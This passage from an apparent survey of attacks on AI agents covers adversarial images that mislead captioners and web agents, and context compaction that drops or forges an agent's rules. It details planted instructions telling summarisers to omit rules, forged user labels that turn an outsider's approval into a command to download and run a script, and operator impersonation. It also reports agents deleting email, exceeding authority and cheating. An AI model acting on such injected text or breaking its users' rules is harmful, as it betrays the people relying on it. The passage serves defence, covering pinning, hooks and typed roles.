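Captions raised the risk even when GPT-4o wrote them itself, and a second experiment by Wu and colleagues suggests why. They placed an altered image and three normal ones on a blank background and asked a model to pick the image that matched the attacker's description. The attack succeeded in 29% of cases when the altered image was 128 pixels wide in a 2,048-pixel screenshot, and in 55% when it was 256 pixels wide in a 512-pixel one. Adding text that described the original image cut these rates to 13%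 and 38%. A captioner that receives only the image lacks both protections, because the image fills its whole view and no nearby text contradicts it.

### From a bad caption to a bad action

GPT-4o reached the attacker's goal in about one run for every three bad captions from the open-weight captioner. It could compare the caption with the screenshot, where the photo still looked normal, and it could refuse an order unrelated to its task. An agent that believes the caption may also fail at the attacker's task, just as agents fail at their users' tasks.

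The success of a captioner attack depends heavily on how well the outer agent resists it. When GPT-4V was the outer agent, the same attack succeeded in 67% of runs. Wu and colleagues guess that GPT-4o resisted it more often because OpenAI had trained it to give less authority to instructions from untrusted sources. When they trace attacks through a graph of an agent's components, they therefore rate a caption by what an agent would do if it followed the caption perfectly. By that measure, the captioner was equally unsafe in both systems, and a developer who replaced GPT-4o with a more trusting model could double the damage without changing the captioner.

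When GPT-4o wrote the captions, the ratio of successful runs to bad captions was higher, at one to two. An agent has less reason to doubt a wrong description of a phone's colour than an order in capitals. But the altered photo was also in the screenshot and could have misled GPT-4o directly, and the figures don't show how much the caption and the photo each contributed.

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, repeated the captioner attack with a different outer agent and a stricter measure. Their agent used the open model CogVLM and received captions from BLIP-2, an open-weight captioner. An attack counted only if the browser clicked on the attacker's item at a point where the agent would otherwise have chosen another. The captioner attack succeeded at 8.9% or 9.3% of these decision points, depending on how the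 harness presented the page. When Han and colleagues calculated the pixel changes using CogVLM itself, the rates were 96.2% and 95.8%.

The 9% and Wu and colleagues' 31% measure different goals in different agents, and Han and colleagues also required one altered image to work for many user requests, so the figures don't show that the captioner attack has become weaker. Their comparison does show that controlling the caption may be of little use to an attacker who needs one particular click. A harness usually discards most of what the acting model writes and executes only a short command, such as a click on item 3. The attacker's item may have a different number each time the page loads, so a caption calculated in advance cannot name it. Han and colleagues handled this by simulating many page layouts and concentrating on the few words that the harness would execute, which cut the number of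 tokens they had to control by 87.4% on average.

### Defences tested on the captioning agent

Wu and colleagues tried several defences against the attack on the open-weight captioner, again with GPT-4o as the outer agent.

| Defence | Runs that reached the attacker's goal |
|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| Prompt: trust images over their descriptions and ignore planted instructions | No improvement |
| Prompt: stop at any conflict or planted instruction | No improvement |
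| GPT-4o paraphrases the untrusted text | 27.5% |
| GPT-4o captions each image again and replaces conflicting text | Close to zero |

The warning prompts failed even though the agent had the screenshot and could have checked the captions against it. GPT-4o caught the conflicts when it received each image separately, so the comparison is probably hard to make with small pictures in a crowded screenshot.

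Paraphrasing keeps the meaning of a text, and the harm here came from the meaning. A false price is still false after GPT-4o rewords it. Ye and colleagues' forged reasoning did lose most of its effect when they reworded it, because that attack depended on style.

Captioning each image again worked much better, but it needs an extra model call for every image, and 70% of the pages in these tests had more than ten images. It also gives the attacker a second captioner to target. An attacker who knows about the check can calculate pixel changes on CLIP and use them to manipulate GPT-4o's captions. Wu and colleagues did not run this attack against the finished defence, but they used their earlier measurement to put an upper bound of 38% on its success.

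### Closed captioners in 2026

That bound applies only to Wu and colleagues' 2024 attack. Ding, Xia and colleagues have since developed a stronger one, described in *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). They altered 100 photographs to make closed models output a sentence of their choice, such as a recommendation to search for a certain website, and then asked the models to caption the photographs.

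Their method first adds a very faint copy of the sentence to the photo. This had little effect by itself unless the prompt asked whether the image contained text. They then used CLIP to calculate further pixel changes that pulled the photo towards both the meaning of the sentence and a picture of the sentence in white letters on black. The picture of the sentence mattered most, and without it success on GPT-4o fell from 74% to 22%. Together, all the changes altered each colour value by at most 16 steps, about the same limit as in Wu and colleagues' experiments.

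| Closed model writing the caption | Success of the new attack | Mean similarity to the target, from 0 to 1 | Success of Wu and colleagues' CLIP attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 0.34 | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 0.25 | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 81% | 0.35 | 4% |
| Claude 4.5 | 7% | 0.03 | 0% |

The success rates are based on a lenient threshold. A language model scored each caption's similarity to the target sentence, and any score above 0.3 counted as a success. The mean scores suggest that many captions only partly matched the target. The attack matched its target more closely when the model was asked a question about an image and the target was a short wrong answer, with a mean score of 0.82 on GPT-4o.

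The 2024 CLIP attack succeeded far less often in Ding and colleagues' tests than the 38% Wu and colleagues measured, probably because Ding's team asked for a specific sentence, while Wu's team had asked for descriptions of other pictures. Closed captioners used to offer some protection against relayed instructions, but that protection has weakened for three of these four models. Ding and colleagues did not connect the captions to an agent, so their success rates apply only to the captions.

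Bouzidi, Mkpong and Al Faruque (2026), in *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?*, tested altered images on assistants that store a user's pictures and their captions in long-term memory. In one example, a photo of a meal containing an allergen becomes a memory of a safe meal. The researchers altered images without access to the target system, again using versions of CLIP, and later asked the assistant about them. With GPT-4o, the answer contained the false claim in 37.5% to 81.3% of cases, depending on which of five memory systems stored the picture. These assistants can retrieve the image along with its caption, and either could cause the wrong answer, so the results don't isolate the effect of captioning.

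### Models that see the image directly

Many current agents have no captioner and process screenshots directly. In *Adversarial attacks against Modern Vision-Language Models*, Paredes La Torre (2026) tested two such agents in a mock online shop, running 630 trials per attack with the same bound on pixel changes as Wu and colleagues.

| Condition | LLaVA-v1.5-7B bought the wrong item | Qwen2.5-VL-7B bought the wrong item |
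|---|---|---|
| No attack | 9.8% | 1.7% |
| Two attacks calculated on the agent's own model | 52.6% and 53.8% | 6.5% and 7.7% |
| Attack calculated on CLIP | 66.9% | 15.5% |

Paredes La Torre reports the last two rows as attack success rates, but they equal 100% minus the share of correct purchases, so they include mistakes the agents would have made without the attack. The attack on CLIP raised these rates by about 57 percentage points for LLaVA and 14 for Qwen.

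Despite the large gap between the two models, the Qwen family is not safe. Han and colleagues attacked an earlier model, Qwen2-VL-7B, on pages from 13 public websites and caused the intended click at 92.5% of decision points. Their attack used the model's weights and accounted for how the harness turned its output into a click, so Qwen2.5-VL's good result may partly reflect weaker attacks. They measured their main results on the same page layouts they had used to calculate the changes, which favours the attacker. Small thumbnails made the attack less effective, and it succeeded 69% to 80% of the time on home-service listings, compared with 90% to 98% on retail ones.

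In these tests, a bad choice usually became a completed action. Across five models, Han and colleagues' attack produced the targeted click in 90.0% of cases, and 86.9% of full runs ended in the purchase, booking or choice of provider that the attacker wanted. Attacks that produce a bad caption but not a bad outcome therefore seem to fail mostly before the click.

An image can keep influencing an agent after the harness removes it. In *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache*, Dobre, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) studied the key-value cache, where a model stores intermediate results for text it has already processed to avoid recomputing them. They altered images so that an open Qwen model would behave normally until the user asked a particular question, then recommend a certain stock or political party. An ordinary attack stopped working once the model could no longer attend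 to the image. Images designed to survive removal succeeded in up to about 90% of conversations, because they still influenced the model through the cached results for later text.

When Dobre and colleagues rebuilt the cache with the clean image and the same conversation text, the attack never worked. One advantage of a separate captioner is therefore that it passes only text to the outer agent, so an attacker can influence the agent only through the caption's wording. A developer loses that advantage if the same model captions an image and then continues from its cache.

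### Blurring, robust encoders and agent training

Image purification alters a picture before the model processes it, to try to destroy calculated pixel changes while keeping the visible content. Bouzidi and colleagues blurred images or compressed them heavily as JPEGs before GPT-4o-mini captioned them for four memory systems. Average attack success fell from 35.9% to 15.6% with blurring and to 18.8% with compression, and the assistants' ordinary answers were barely worse. Each system's percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests only 16 test questions per system, so the difference between the two methods is too small to matter. Testing ordinary answers about meals and products may also fail to reveal a drawback, since a blur strong enough to disrupt the attack could make the print on Norholt's load plate unreadable.

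Checking the caption instead of the image did not work. Screening each caption with a language model before storage had no effect on attack success, because a false caption is as fluent and plausible as a true one. A filter that measured how far the wording had drifted blocked 17 of 20 planted captions, but attack success dropped in only one of the four systems because the others could still find the stored conversation through the user's own words.

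The attacker in these purification tests did not adapt to the defence, and Bouzidi and colleagues warn that newer attacks may survive it. An attacker who knows that the harness applies a blur B can account for it by maximising log π(z | B(x + δ)). Han and colleagues did the equivalent for the resizing and cropping inside their agents by rewriting those steps so that gradients can pass through them. A random transformation is harder to plan for, but the attacker can optimise the average over many random versions. Resizing alone is a poor defence against calculated changes, since Wu and colleagues found that it made little difference to their CLIP attack.

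Adversarial training addresses the weakness in the model itself. Developers calculate harmful pixel changes during training and teach the vision encoder, the part that turns an image into vectors, to treat the altered image like the original. Researchers have applied this to CLIP and to captioning, but it covers only changes of roughly the size and kind used in training. It does not stop attacks that use readable text, which a useful encoder has to preserve. A defender who installs a hardened encoder should test the finished captioner with attacks computed from the gradients of its new weights, because testing it with images made for the old encoder would overstate its robustness.

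The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes other methods. BlueSuffix cleans both the image and the text, but it is meant to stop users from extracting forbidden answers. MMCert covers models that combine several kinds of input, and it provides a mathematical guarantee by smoothing their predictions over random variations. That approach suits a choice among fixed answers better than free text, where two good captions may share few words.

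Developers can also train the agent that acts to resist attacks. *Dual-Modality Multi-Stage Adversarial Safety Training* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that receive both a screenshot and a text outline of a page. The attacker adds visible elements to the page, such as a false error message with a form, to obtain the user's private data. In the paper's first test, on Google's Gemma-3-27B, the attack succeeded in 24.1% of episodes when it altered only the text outline, 34.4% when it altered only the screenshot and 35.7% when it altered both.

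The training has three stages. A smaller model, Gemma-3-12B, first imitates a stronger one. It then learns from attacked pages, each paired with the correct action for the clean page and reasoning that ignores the attack. Finally, it plays both attacker and agent in repeated contests, and reinforcement learning rewards whichever role wins. Liu and colleagues tested the result on 100 VisualWebArena tasks held out from training.

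| Agent | Leaked private data | Completed the task safely |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.2% | 6.2% |
| Untrained, with a security prompt | 8.2% | 3.1% |
| Trained | 21.4% | 10.2% |
| Trained, with a security prompt | 7.2% | 8.2% |

The security prompt alone prevented most leaks, largely by making the agent avoid acting. Training halved the leaks without making the agent avoid acting, although the apparent gain in completed tasks is within the margin of error. The attacker in this test was a fixed copy of the 27-billion-parameter model, which wrote new attacks for each page but did not learn from the trained agent's responses. In the contests, an attacker with ten rounds of practice became specialised in beating trained agents. The results also apply only to visible page elements, so they do not measure protection against small pixel changes or the safety of a captioner.

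Zhang and colleagues tested an attacker who learns from the defence. Their pop-ups contain harmless-looking requests to sign in, prove you are human or allow notifications, and clicking the button opens the attacker's page or starts a download. For each defence, a language model revised the pop-up's wording and appearance for up to ten rounds, using the defence's own explanations as feedback. The attack succeeded in about 92% of cases on average, both against 10 defences for agents that see only screenshots and against 11 for agents that also receive a list of the page's elements. The defences included image classifiers, checks on each proposed action and warning prompts.

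Zhang and colleagues' agents saw the pop-ups directly, but a captioner would have trouble with them too. Even an accurate caption, such as "The site asks visitors to sign in before continuing", would pass the attacker's request to the outer agent without showing where the button leads.

### Speech and video

Wu and colleagues' objective can also be applied to speech. If x is a recording, z a false transcript and δ a faint noise, an attacker with the weights of a transcription model can search for the noise in the same way. An attacker can also speak an instruction without doing this search, because a faithful transcriber writes down whatever a caller says. The success rates for photographs and screenshots do not show how often either attack works on a meeting transcriber or a video describer, because these receive sound or many frames in sequence.

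Developers who protect a model that takes several kinds of input need to retest it on every kind. *Safety in Embodied AI* describes work by Wang and colleagues, who found that training such a model against attacks on one input can make it less robust to attacks on another. They propose training against attacks on several inputs together.

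## Conversation summaries that lose the agent's rules

Compaction can cost an agent one of its rules even when nobody attacks the summariser.

### How compaction works

Most agents run the same loop, which Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, describe in detail. The harness sends the model a system prompt, descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far. The model replies, often with a request to use a tool, and the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. A single user request can set off dozens of these rounds, so the conversation grows until it approaches the limit of the context window. Compaction then takes four steps:

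1. The harness, or the model provider's service, detects that the conversation has passed a threshold. Most coding agents set this at 90% to 95% of the context window, according to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. For Claude models on Amazon's cloud, AWS's *Compaction* gives a default of 150,000 tokens.
2. A model receives the conversation and a prompt asking for a summary. This is often the same model as the outer agent, in a separate call.
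3. The harness replaces the old turns with the summary. It keeps the system prompt and, in some products, the most recent turns.
4. The agent continues from the shortened conversation.

The prompt in the second step is mainly about progress. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's default version, which tells the model to include anything that would help it continue, such as the current state, next steps and lessons learned. It doesn't mention rules. The prompt for OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, lists lasting constraints as one of six items to include. Developers can write their own prompt, but on Amazon's service it replaces the default entirely, so they have to repeat any default instructions they want to keep.

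The harness usually keeps the full transcript on disk but doesn't send it to the model again, because summarising it from scratch for every request would cost too much. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that turning 800,000 tokens of history into a 100,000-token summary with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes. The next compaction therefore starts from the previous summary. A rule that the first summary omits will be missing from later ones too, unless someone restates it.

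### Why a summary can omit a standing rule

Suppose Norholt's customer tells its purchasing agent at the start of a session never to send email outside the company. Hours later, the harness compacts the conversation. The summary correctly lists the suppliers the agent has compared, the prices it found and the orders it still has to place, so the agent can carry on. But if the summary omits the email rule, the agent has one less reason to refuse when it reads that buyers must send Norholt their current contracts.

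*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why summaries can lose this kind of rule. A progress report covers what the agent has done and what remains, while a ban describes something that should not happen, so the report seems complete without it. Salle and colleagues similarly explain that the agent can continue its task without the rule, although it may not do so correctly.

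The summariser also has to choose what to keep before the next request arrives. Tirmazi and colleagues model this as one party holding the conversation and sending a message to another, who will later receive a question and cannot ask for more information. They prove that the smallest summary that is enough to answer a given set of questions, at a given error rate, is exactly as long as the shortest such message. This length is the problem's one-way communication complexity, so known results about it apply to compaction.

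Real summarisers can fall well short of the theoretical optimum. Tirmazi and colleagues put 15,000 items into a conversation and told Anthropic's compaction service that later questions would only be about whether an item was on the list. The answers were little better than guesses, while a Bloom filter, a standard data structure, made far fewer errors at the same size. An email ban, however, fits in one sentence, so a summariser rarely has to drop it for lack of space. When the ban is lost, the summariser has usually kept something else instead, which a harness can correct.

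### The Governance Decay experiments

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured how often compaction leads an agent to break a rule it had been following. The measure is

Δ = v(C(H), r) − v(H, r)

where H is the conversation including the rule, C(H) is the compacted version, r is a request that the rule forbids, and v is the probability that the agent breaks the rule. Since both terms use the same request, Δ is the change that compaction causes.

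In every run of Chen's benchmark, the agent receives a rule, works through a long series of harmless turns, and then receives a request that it would normally fulfil by breaking the rule, such as emailing a draft contract to an outside lawyer. The agent answers with a single tool call. A program checks the call for the forbidden effect, such as a recipient outside the company's domain, without executing it.

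Five of the nine tasks use company rules that a model could not guess: the email ban, a purchase limit, an approved region for deployments, a set channel for status reports and an English-only policy. The other four forbid actions that models often refuse anyway, such as deleting a production database or disclosing a customer's social security number.

Chen tested each task three times on seven models under seven conditions, for 1,323 runs, or 189 per condition. With the rule in full view, no agent broke it. After one compaction, agents broke it in 30% of runs. The rate was 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, but 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0% for GLM-5.1. Agents that never received a rule took the forbidden action in 47% of runs, so the summaries preserved some of the rules' effect overall.

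Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points on average for the company rules, and by 62 points for the email ban. The increase was only 6 points for the four actions that models tend to refuse. A safety test that covers only obviously dangerous actions would therefore miss most of the problem.

For five of the models, Chen had another language model judge whether each summary still contained the rule. Agents broke the rule in 0% of the 90 runs where it was present and 38% of the 315 runs where it was missing. These counts include runs with attacks on the summariser. A keyword search covering all seven models gave similar rates of 1% and 43%.

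This pattern might exist because models that write good summaries also act more cautiously, so Chen edited the summaries directly. GLM-5.1 broke the company rules in 60% of runs when the summary left them out, and in none after Chen put them back. It also followed the rules in an uncompacted conversation of 5,900 tokens, so length alone was not the cause.

Ying and colleagues found the same pattern with five models doing four kinds of operational work, such as restoring a cloud service. Agents exceeded their authority in 0% of runs when they had the full conversation or a summary that kept the limits on their authority, and in 87% when the summary omitted those limits. The researchers removed the limits deliberately, so the study doesn't measure how often summarisers drop them.

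The benchmark forced the summariser to be brief, so Chen's 30% is not an estimate for any particular product either. When Chen cut the word limit from 300 to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Violations also rose with repeated compaction, reaching 78% after four rounds.

The violation rate also depended on how the conversation was shortened. Dropping the oldest messages was the worst of four methods, at 38%, while a method that always kept the first turn had no violations, because the rule was in that turn. In smaller tests with existing agent frameworks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke the rule in 19 of 20 runs with the summariser from LangMem, a memory library, and in all 20 with a component of Microsoft's AutoGen that keeps only recent messages.

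### Separating the summariser from the agent

In the main tests, each model acted on summaries it had written itself. To find out which role caused the failures, Chen had three models act on one another's summaries. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent broke a company rule, with 15 runs per cell.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
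|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM's good result in the main tests came mostly from the summaries it wrote, rather than from being a more obedient agent than the others. Its violation rate rose from 7% with its own summaries to 53% with DeepSeek's or Claude's. DeepSeek's rate fell from 93% to 13% when it worked from GLM's summaries.

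Violations depend mostly on the summariser but also on the agent, although Chen concludes that the agent has no effect. With DeepSeek's summaries, Claude broke the rules about a third as often as DeepSeek did. Still, agents broke a rule in about 4 of 45 runs with GLM's summaries, compared with 27 with DeepSeek's and 24 with Claude's, a difference too large to attribute to the small sample. A developer who switches to a cheaper summariser should therefore test again for lost rules, even if the outer agent stays the same.

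### Lost rules in longer and more realistic sessions

Wang and colleagues tested much longer conversations, mostly of about 100,000 tokens. They added one of 15 user rules, usually to the first message, and checked whether it survived compaction. On average, only 17% of rules did. That average includes two methods that shorten text without having a language model write a summary, and these kept almost nothing.

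Reliability also varied with the kind of conversation. With a prompt that reserves a section for constraints, GPT-5.4 mini kept 98% of rules in research sessions but 6.7% in long chats. The chats may be an unusually hard case, since Wang and colleagues built each one by joining many separate conversations. But in another set, taken from real software issues, no summariser kept more than 28.6% of the rules.

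In a separate test, a user asked an agent running on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards the user only told it to keep going, and it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summary omitted the rule, or 37%, and in 2 of the 25 whose summary kept it. The 37% is close to Chen's 38%, although the 100 sessions came from only 20 summaries, each continued in five ways.

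Salle and colleagues studied stronger models on a programming benchmark that requires an agent to recreate a piece of software. The benchmark's three rules forbid copying the original, using the internet and submitting unoriginal work. On average, the first summary left out about one rule and the tenth about two, even though the summary prompt included a request for constraints.

| Model | Rules missing per summary, out of 3 | Summaries missing all 3 |
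|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

All three models have successors, and the spread among the three suggests that newer models may do better, but ordinary benchmark scores would not show whether they do. The scores of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 hardly changed when Salle and colleagues made compaction more or less frequent, because an agent can recover its progress by rereading its own files. It cannot recover a rule this way if the rule appeared only in the conversation.

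The same researchers examined 269 constraints that users had given in 44 real coding sessions. The next summary kept 81% of them, a far higher share than in Wang and colleagues' tests. It lost 6% of the constraints about what to build, 36% of those about how to work, and 37% of those about what not to do or touch, which would include a ban on outside email.

A missing rule does not always explain misconduct. In the programming benchmark, cheating began before the first compaction, while the agent could still see the rules. Salle and colleagues suggest that misconduct may sometimes cause the omission, since an agent already breaking a rule has little incentive to repeat it in the summary.

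### How an attacker can cause the loss

An attacker who wants an agent to break a rule can first try to remove the rule from the agent's context. Chen describes two ways to do this for an attacker who controls only material that the agent reads, such as a web page or a tool's output.

One method is to supply a large amount of harmless-looking text, which makes the conversation reach the compaction threshold sooner and competes with the rule for space in the summary. Compaction always took place in the benchmark, so the results measure only the competition for space.

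The other method is to include an instruction for the summariser to leave the rules out. The added text contains no instructions for the outer agent. The harm comes later, when the agent receives a forbidden request and no longer has the rule against it. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) examines a related attack, in which the attacker forges statements so that the summary attributes them to the user.

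In the main tests, neither attack raised the overall violation rate, which was 30% with compaction alone, 26% with bulk text and 28% with a fixed instruction to the summariser. But the effects varied by model. GLM-5.1's rate rose from 0% to 22% with the fixed instruction, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's rose from 4% to 19% with bulk text. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate fell from 19% to 0% under both attacks.

Chen then tried six versions of the instruction, which gave different reasons for the omission or claimed different authority, and recorded the most successful one for each model. These tests used only the company rules, so the rates are higher than in the main tests.

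| Material added to the conversation | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long document, no instruction | 85% | 40% | 40% |
| Fixed instruction | 95% | 55% | 0% |
| Best of six instructions | 100% | 85% | 65% |

Claude never broke the rules with the fixed instruction, but it did in 65% of runs with the best version of the attack. A defender who tested only the fixed instruction would have judged Claude safe, so tests of the summariser have to vary the attack.

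The instruction accounts for only part of the 65% violation rate. The long document alone produced violations in 40% of runs, so the best instruction added 25 points. The fixed instruction reduced violations, possibly because Claude recognised it as suspicious, but Chen did not test this explanation. Reporting the best of six results also slightly overstates success, because chance helps decide which version comes first. However, an attacker who searched automatically could probably find a stronger instruction than those on Chen's short list.

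### Constraint pinning

Chen's remedy, constraint pinning, preserves rules without relying on the summariser. The harness copies each rule into a separate store that compaction never touches. After every compaction, it inserts the rules word for word into the new context and checks that they are there. This requires no change to the model or its tools.

Pinning reduced violations to 0% for all seven models in the main tests, with and without the two attacks. The rule took up about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token conversation. An attack on the summariser's wording has little chance of affecting the rule, because the harness adds it after the summariser has finished.

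A rule that appears in every new context might make an agent refuse too much. Chen checked this with seven permitted requests, such as emails to colleagues and purchases below the limit. Agents with pinned rules completed them 99% of the time, compared with 90% when the rule was in the ordinary conversation. Pinning still worked when Chen surrounded the relevant rule with 15 others.

A warning to distrust outside content, another common defence, did not help. The violation rate was 43% with the warning and 40% with no defence, since the warning doesn't restore a missing rule.

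#### Finding the rules to pin

The harness has to identify which rules to pin. Chen's method works only on rules that can be quoted, so it doesn't cover expectations that nobody has written down.

Wang and colleagues built a tool for this step. A small model reads each user message as it arrives and adds any lasting rule to a list, which the harness attaches to the summary. The list kept 90% to 95% of the rules in the three kinds of conversation they tested. Telling the summariser to preserve constraints kept less than 40% of the rules in the long chats. However, the test rules were easy to recognise because most stated that they applied for the rest of the session.

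The tool reads only user messages, so it would miss a rule the agent had loaded from a company document. This restriction improves security, because if a harness pinned rules from any source, a sentence on a stranger's page could stay in the agent's context permanently.

An agent may disobey a rule even when the rule survives compaction. When Wang and colleagues restated the ban on deletions directly after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions, down from 30. In one of those 13, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. Chen's agents always obeyed pinned rules in the main tests, but they ran on different models from Wang's and made only one decision after compaction.

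#### Rules in the system message

In Chen's tests, keeping a rule in the system message worked as well as pinning it, and there were no violations after plain compaction or an attack on the summariser. Many harnesses send the system message unchanged with every call, so the summariser cannot drop the rule. When Chen moved the same rule elsewhere, compaction raised violations by 50 points when the rule was in a standing user instruction, 45 in a memory entry and 33 in a tool's output.

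The system message is a good place for rules the developer knows in advance. It is less useful for a rule a user adds during the session, or one that arrives with a file, unless the harness copies the rule there.

Claude Code protects some rules in a similar way, by reloading most of its startup instructions after compaction. However, Anthropic warns that rules attached to particular folders or file types enter the conversation later and are lost when compaction summarises it. Anthropic advises users to put any rule that must last in the project's main CLAUDE.md file, which holds standing instructions. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* also describes an API option that keeps recent turns word for word, but this doesn't protect a rule given at the start of a long session.

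#### Impersonated operators

Pinning failed in some runs when an attacker posed as the operator, the person or organisation in charge of the agent, and said the pinned rule no longer applied. When this false message was in the recent part of the conversation, which the harness had not summarised, agents broke the rule in 17% of runs. The rate was 10% when Chen added a label saying that only the operator could change the rule and that nothing in the conversation could override it. Each test had 60 runs, so the difference is about four runs and the label's benefit is uncertain. When the false message was in a tool's output, which the summariser then processed, the attack succeeded in only 2% of runs.

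Operators sometimes change their rules, so an agent can't ignore every announcement of a change. But genuine and false announcements both appear as text in the same context, and the agent has no reliable way to tell them apart. Chen therefore argues that operators need a separate channel that text in the conversation cannot imitate.

Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) built a channel of this kind for user messages in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*. The harness attaches a cryptographic tag to each message when it arrives and carries the message through compaction unchanged. A separate program uses only the tagged messages to decide which tool calls to permit, and it permits none if a message is missing. An impersonator's text has no valid tag, so it cannot widen the agent's permissions, even if the agent believes it.

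A harness can avoid this problem for some rules by enforcing them in code. Anthropic notes that Claude treats CLAUDE.md as context, not as enforced settings, and recommends using a hook (code that runs before a tool call) to block any action that Claude must never take. A hook that compares each recipient's address with the company's domain would enforce the email ban even if the summary left it out.

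## Conversation summaries that credit an outsider's words to the user

Compaction can also give an agent a permission that its user never granted. If Norholt's page includes a claim that the customer has already approved an order, and the summary lists that claim among the customer's instructions, the purchasing agent will treat it as the customer's decision.

### How a harness loses track of who spoke

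The harness stores each message as a record with one field for its role (user, assistant or tool) and another for its text. A web page's author can influence the text of a tool result but not its role. Some harnesses lose this protection when they compact the conversation, because they join all the messages into one string and mark each message's role with a short text label at its start. Arshan Dabirsiaghi calls this flattening in *Compaction Laundering*.

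The labels are ordinary text, so an outsider can type them too. Suppose a line on Norholt's page begins with the user's label and then states that orders from Norholt need no further confirmation. The line is clearly part of a web page in the stored record, but once the record is flattened into a string, it looks like the start of a new message from the customer. Programmers usually prevent this confusion by escaping, a step the vulnerable harnesses skip, which means altering any copy of a label inside a message so that it no longer looks real.

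A good summariser then makes the problem worse, because it is meant to record what the user wants and has approved, and it copies the forged line into that part of the summary as if it were real. Telling it not to obey instructions in the history has limited effect, because it can record the line without obeying it. The harness then drops the original page from the context and inserts the summary as a user message.

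### Nine harnesses compared

Dabirsiaghi planted the same false approval in the tool output of nine coding agents. He ran each agent's real summary prompt five times on each of three models, formatting the conversation as the agent's harness does. Another language model judged whether the summary attributed the approval to the user.

| How the summariser receives the conversation | Harness | Summaries that credited the approval to the user |
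|---|---|---|
| One string with text labels | pi, opencode, Aider | 15 of 15 each |
| One string with text labels | OpenHands | 14 of 15 |
| One string with text labels | Cline | 13 of 15 |
| Separate messages with typed roles | Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Continue | 0 of 15 each |

The attack therefore worked 87% to 100% of the time in the flattening harnesses and never in the others. Summaries from the typed harnesses often still mentioned the approval, but as something the agent had read in a document.

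These harnesses also differ in their prompts, so the table alone doesn't prove that flattening is the cause. Two further tests provide stronger evidence. With pi's prompt, 87% of summaries credited the attacker's words to the user when those words carried the forged label, compared with 6% when they didn't. Dabirsiaghi also gave Gemini CLI's prompt a flattened conversation, which the real product never does. Its summaries then credited the attacker's words to the user in 46% to 62% of cases, depending on the model. Removing the prompt's rule against following injected instructions raised that range to 53% to 86%, so the rule helped but did not solve the problem.

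Compacting again does not remove the error. Dabirsiaghi summarised 54 conversations five times in a row, and whenever the first summary contained the planted claim, the later ones did too. Defenders therefore need to prevent the error in the first compaction.

### From a false approval to the attacker's command

A false approval in a summary does harm only if the agent acts on it. In Dabirsiaghi's tests, the approval covered a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. He gave the summaries to a fresh agent in a disposable container, with a harmless script and no confirmation step. He also varied the length of the original conversation.

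| Conversation length in tokens | Summary credited the approval to the user | Agent ran the command |
|---|---|---|
| About 2,400 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| About 26,000 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| About 112,000 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| About 263,000 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Whether the approval was real or forged, the agent ran the command in 5 of 5 runs at 26,000 tokens and 2 of 5 at 263,000. It therefore did not become better at spotting the forgery in long conversations. Dabirsiaghi attributes the drop to the approval being less prominent in the summary of a long session, which makes the agent more inclined to investigate first. Moving the forged line to the end of a long conversation raised the number of runs in which the agent ran the command to 4 of 5, while planting the line four times lowered it to 0 of 5. Each condition had only five runs, so these figures show a direction at best.

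In real use, the agent reads the malicious page before the summariser does, but the staged tests left out this step. Dabirsiaghi therefore ran the whole attack in pi, with a scripted user whose software tests were failing and a setup guide controlled by the attacker. The agent did not run the script before compaction in any of the six attacked sessions. After compaction, the user wrote "ok, what's next?", and the agent ran the script in three of the six. It never ran the script after compaction in the five comparable sessions without the forged line.

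In one of the successful attacks, the agent had inspected the script without running it and had told the user so. The summary kept the agent's concerns, including that the script would arrive over an unencrypted connection, but added that the user had now approved running it. In other sessions the summary kept the agent's refusal, and the agent refused again. The user's next message also mattered. When it was only "ok", the agent did nothing in three sessions, even though two of the summaries contained the false approval. The result of about half therefore applies only to one product, one model and one way of continuing the conversation.

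An attacker can also forge the agent's own words, such as a statement that it has checked the script and found it safe, but this worked poorly. A summariser can compare a claimed check with the tool results around it, which it can't do for a claimed approval. When the conversation contained a genuine, detailed security check by the agent, the various forgeries led to only one execution in 40 attacked runs, so it helps if agents write down their security concerns instead of silently declining.

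A forged statement can also forbid something. Dabirsiaghi planted a rule against touching a folder of login code and then gave the agent a task that required editing it. The agent's plan avoided the folder in 92% of cases, compared with 98% when the user had really given the rule and 6% when nobody had. An attacker could use this to keep a code reviewer away from a file with a hidden flaw.

### Two repairs in the harness

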